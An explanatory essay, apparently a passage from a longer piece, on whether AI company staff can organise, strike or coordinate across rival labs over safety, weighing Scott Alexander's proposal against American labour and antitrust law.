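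A threat to leave over safety would be harder to organise. Slowing the company down would probably reduce the value of the employees' shares, and no rival is likely to offer all of them jobs building AI more slowly. The most powerful collective action AI staff have taken so far also defeated OpenAI's board, which was supposed to restrain the company and had a duty to put its mission ahead of profit.

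### The Coalition and Alexander's proposal

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. The Irish Times reports that it began as a small unofficial project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people considering leaving should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". It is unclear how many current employees belong to the Coalition, and nobody has reported that it has bargained with a company.

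Alexander recommended the Coalition in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had earlier argued against telling all worried employees to quit, and Mowshowitz answered with a long rebuttal, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. In the later post, Alexander tried to help both sides, but most of his advice was for people who stay.

Alexander's main argument is that AI researchers don't need most of what a traditional union provides. Baristas at a company like Starbucks are easy to replace, so they need the law to make the company negotiate. Alexander thinks an AI company will want to negotiate anyway if a dozen of its top researchers threaten to leave. The researchers could therefore skip official recognition, which usually requires winning a secret ballot, and form an "OpenAI Research Council" with as few as two members.

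Such a group could press for fairer disciplinary procedures. Alexander cites OpenAI's October dismissals and thinks the accusations against the three researchers were false, though the public evidence can't establish that. The group could also demand that the company give independent evaluators access by a fixed date, or disclose how it divides its computing power.

Alexander also thinks an organised staff could help executives who mean to keep their promises. A chief executive who says he will stop if a model looks dangerous is hard to believe, because nobody inside the company can hold him to it. If employees would investigate and protest when he broke his word, outsiders would have more reason to trust him. The arrangement would work only if the employees heard about the breach and protested even when it cost them money.

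Scarcity does not help a junior researcher directly, but an organisation would help her if her famous colleagues were willing to strike on her behalf. OpenAI's best researchers had plenty of leverage in October, but there were no reports of a walkout when the company dismissed three of their colleagues. Perhaps they would have acted if an organisation had existed, or perhaps most of them didn't know whom to believe.

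### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions ("concerted activity"), even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union workers who had walked out of a Baltimore machine shop because it was bitterly cold. Alexander is therefore right that a few researchers can organise informally and have some legal protection.

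But the Act may not cover the researchers with the most leverage. It excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees. Courts also exclude managers who help make company policy. Pachocki is almost certainly outside the Act, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead teams, probably are too. A company might argue that a safety researcher who decides whether a model is fit for release is a manager. Directing a team of AI agents shouldn't make anyone a supervisor, since the agents aren't employees.

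The protest also has to be about the employees' own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it decided that they were worried about the residents and not about themselves. The machine shop workers were complaining about cold that they had to work in. An AI researcher who says a model endangers the public is in much the same position as the nurses.

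The law sometimes protects employees who campaign on political questions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to distribute a newsletter that criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed adding an anti-union law to the state constitution. The Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act can protect political advocacy that helps people as employees, but not if its connection with their jobs is too weak. The Eastex workers wanted to hand out the newsletter in their own time. In 2008 the board's general counsel advised that employers could apply their ordinary work rules to people who left work for political advocacy.

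Alexander's most promising suggestion is to campaign about automation. AI that can do AI research could take researchers' jobs, and job losses are an ordinary labour issue. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wrote about automated research but not about their own jobs, so a company that wanted to punish them could have argued that the letter had nothing to do with working conditions. Mentioning their jobs might have strengthened their legal position, but would also have made them look more self-interested.

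Employees also have to be careful how they criticise their company. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute, which the Court called disloyal.

Mentioning the dispute doesn't always protect workers. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against six sandwich shop workers who had campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick people. An OpenAI employee who publicly called its models dangerous to customers would take a similar risk, even as part of a campaign for a larger safety team.

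Employers may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, but the strikers remain entitled to suitable jobs when they open up. If the strike is a protest against the employer's illegal conduct, the employer must take the strikers back. These rules protect strikers a little more than Alexander suggests when he says that companies can replace them and then fire them because their jobs are filled. An H-1B holder does not lose her visa status by striking, but if the company dismisses her, she normally has a 60-day grace period. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate people with back pay but can't fine it, and cases can take years.

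### Two companies and a model that is harder to monitor

Alexander's main example concerns a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning happens where nobody can read it. In his hypothetical, OpenAI orders its researchers to build one and they object. Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first if they don't. The researchers ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic tried, and are told yes. Neither company then has to worry that the other will race ahead.

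Suppose also that each company has 40 people who could build the model and needs at least 30 of them. A company could dismiss three people who refused and continue, but if 11 refused, the project would stop, and dismissing them wouldn't restart it. Eleven people at each company could therefore stop the design at both, even if most of their colleagues disagreed with them. But if OpenAI could train 11 people from other teams in three months, the refusal would delay its project by only three months unless those people refused too.

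The most natural way for researchers to protest is to stay at work, collect their salaries and refuse only the tasks they object to. Lawyers call this a partial strike, and the company may dismiss them for it. The law is more likely to protect them if they stop work altogether.

| What the 11 might do | Would American labour law protect them? |
|---|---|
| Ask together for more colleagues to share the work of monitoring models | Probably, because this concerns their workload |
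| Refuse to build this model but continue their other work | No |
| Walk out because the model would help automate their jobs | Probably, though the company could hire permanent replacements |
| Walk out because the model would endanger the public | Probably not |
| Leave for good | They need no protection, but forgo their unvested equity |

Alexander accepts that some strikes would not be legally protected. He expects companies to avoid firing dozens of researchers who are nearly impossible to replace, especially as it would make national news. This is plausible for 11 people whom the project can't do without. If only three of them joined the strike, they would have no legal protection and would be too few to deter the company from firing them.

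The call to Anthropic could get the researchers into trouble before any strike began. Companies guard their model architectures, and Anthropic keeps some of this information even from the METR staff it lets work inside the company. An OpenAI researcher who asked Anthropic staff about looped transformers might reveal her employer's plans, and labour law would not excuse that. Staff at both companies could avoid the problem by agreeing, before either company had such a plan, to refuse any design that made reasoning harder to monitor. Each group could then watch its own company, and would usually notice a breach sooner than an outside inspector unless the company hid the project from them.

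### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

Executives have a reason to leave this kind of agreement to their staff. Two people told The New York Times, in the report carried by The Irish Times, that AI companies fear a pause agreed among themselves could get them into trouble under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The companies' worry is reasonable, although a safety agreement between them would not necessarily be illegal.

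Workers are exempt from antitrust law when they act together in their own interests and don't combine with employers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption to make joint demands about pay or workloads, but a demand about a model's design is less certain to qualify.

In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in one case that a refusal to work can be a labour dispute even when the motive is political, which limited the power of federal courts to order the dockworkers back to work. In another, it held that the boycott was illegal because it hurt companies that had no dispute with the union. Anthropic staff would therefore be legally safer striking over Anthropic's own plans than stopping work at Anthropic to put pressure on OpenAI.

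Workers can lose the antitrust exemption if companies are part of the agreement. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep competing equipment out of the city. Alexander admits that his example may be only borderline legal, and that it would look worse if it seemed like a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Amodei.

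He isn't very worried about antitrust law, because he thinks AGI might arrive before a court case ends and any penalty would probably be weak. A researcher should be more cautious, since people who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. The companies could reduce the legal risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint limit, or by asking Congress to permit one.

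### Divided staff, shareholders and rivals

The 1,324 people who signed the July letter are a minority of frontier company employees, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 by the end of September. The signatories agreed only that the world should prepare to slow down, and many of them may not want to strike over it.

Complaints about ordinary working conditions may attract more people. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. Fewer people signed "Pacing the Frontier" across all the companies combined, though Meta is very large and most of its staff don't build frontier models. One organiser told Bansal that colleagues used to think high pay was a fair exchange for the risk of layoffs, but that the monitoring had changed their minds.

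Technology workers have rarely joined unions. The law professor Kate Andrias says in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3% of American workers in professional and technical services belong to one, compared with 6% in the private sector as a whole. The usual explanation is that technology workers are well paid and identify with their company's mission. Andrias adds that believing in the mission can also lead them to organise when the company betrays it. This fits the Google DeepMind staff who turned to a union over military contracts, but Anthropic's staff may not feel betrayed.

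A majority union would also have to represent employees who want to build AI faster. If OpenAI had had one in November 2023, it would almost certainly have supported Altman against the board. An informal group can choose members who agree with one another, but then it can't claim to speak for the whole staff.

Equity creates a further difficulty, because workers usually strike to become better off, while a slowdown could cost researchers who own shares money. If the hypothetical researcher helped bring about a slowdown that cut her company's share price by 20%, her $4m grant would lose $800,000. But a serious accident could also destroy much of the value of her shares, so she has a financial reason to support tests that would prevent one. A long pause would be hardest to reconcile with her finances. She would find it easier to support a pause after selling some of her shares, which many Anthropic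 employees can start to do as the company's lock-up ends.

Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer if staff at OpenAI and Anthropic refused to. If their nearest unorganised rival were six months behind, the refusal would delay the design by about six months. The delay might be valuable if governments used it to set a common rule, and Alexander hopes that an agreement between staff could become the starting point for one. Without such a rule, the two companies would eventually have to choose between falling behind and breaking the agreement, and many of their employees might by then prefer to break it.

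### How long researchers will be hard to replace

AI researchers are trying to automate the work that makes them valuable. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* argued in May 2026 that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before other workers do. Alexander thinks this could begin as soon as 2027 and urges them to act quickly.

Experts disagree about how soon AI research will be fully automated. After METR published a report in November on how much AI was accelerating AI research, many people concluded that full automation was closer than they had thought, and Daniel Kokotajlo now expects it to set off very rapid progress in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, agrees that this could happen but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much. He advises them to prepare also for the possibility that life will still be mostly normal in 2029.

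Researchers would probably lose their leverage gradually. In the example of the looped transformer, a company that needs 30 of its 40 researchers has to stop when 11 refuse. If AI agents allowed it to manage with 10, 31 would have to refuse, which is more than three-quarters of the team. Safety researchers might remain necessary for longer, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but a company can release a model without finishing its safety research.

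If researchers expect to lose their bargaining power, they should use it now to win commitments that will outlast it. A strike that delays one model would have to be repeated to delay the next. A contractual right to refuse certain tasks, or a permanent place for outside evaluators inside the company, would remain after the strikers had become replaceable. These concessions would be safer if a court or regulator could enforce them, because the company might try to withdraw them once it no longer needed its researchers.
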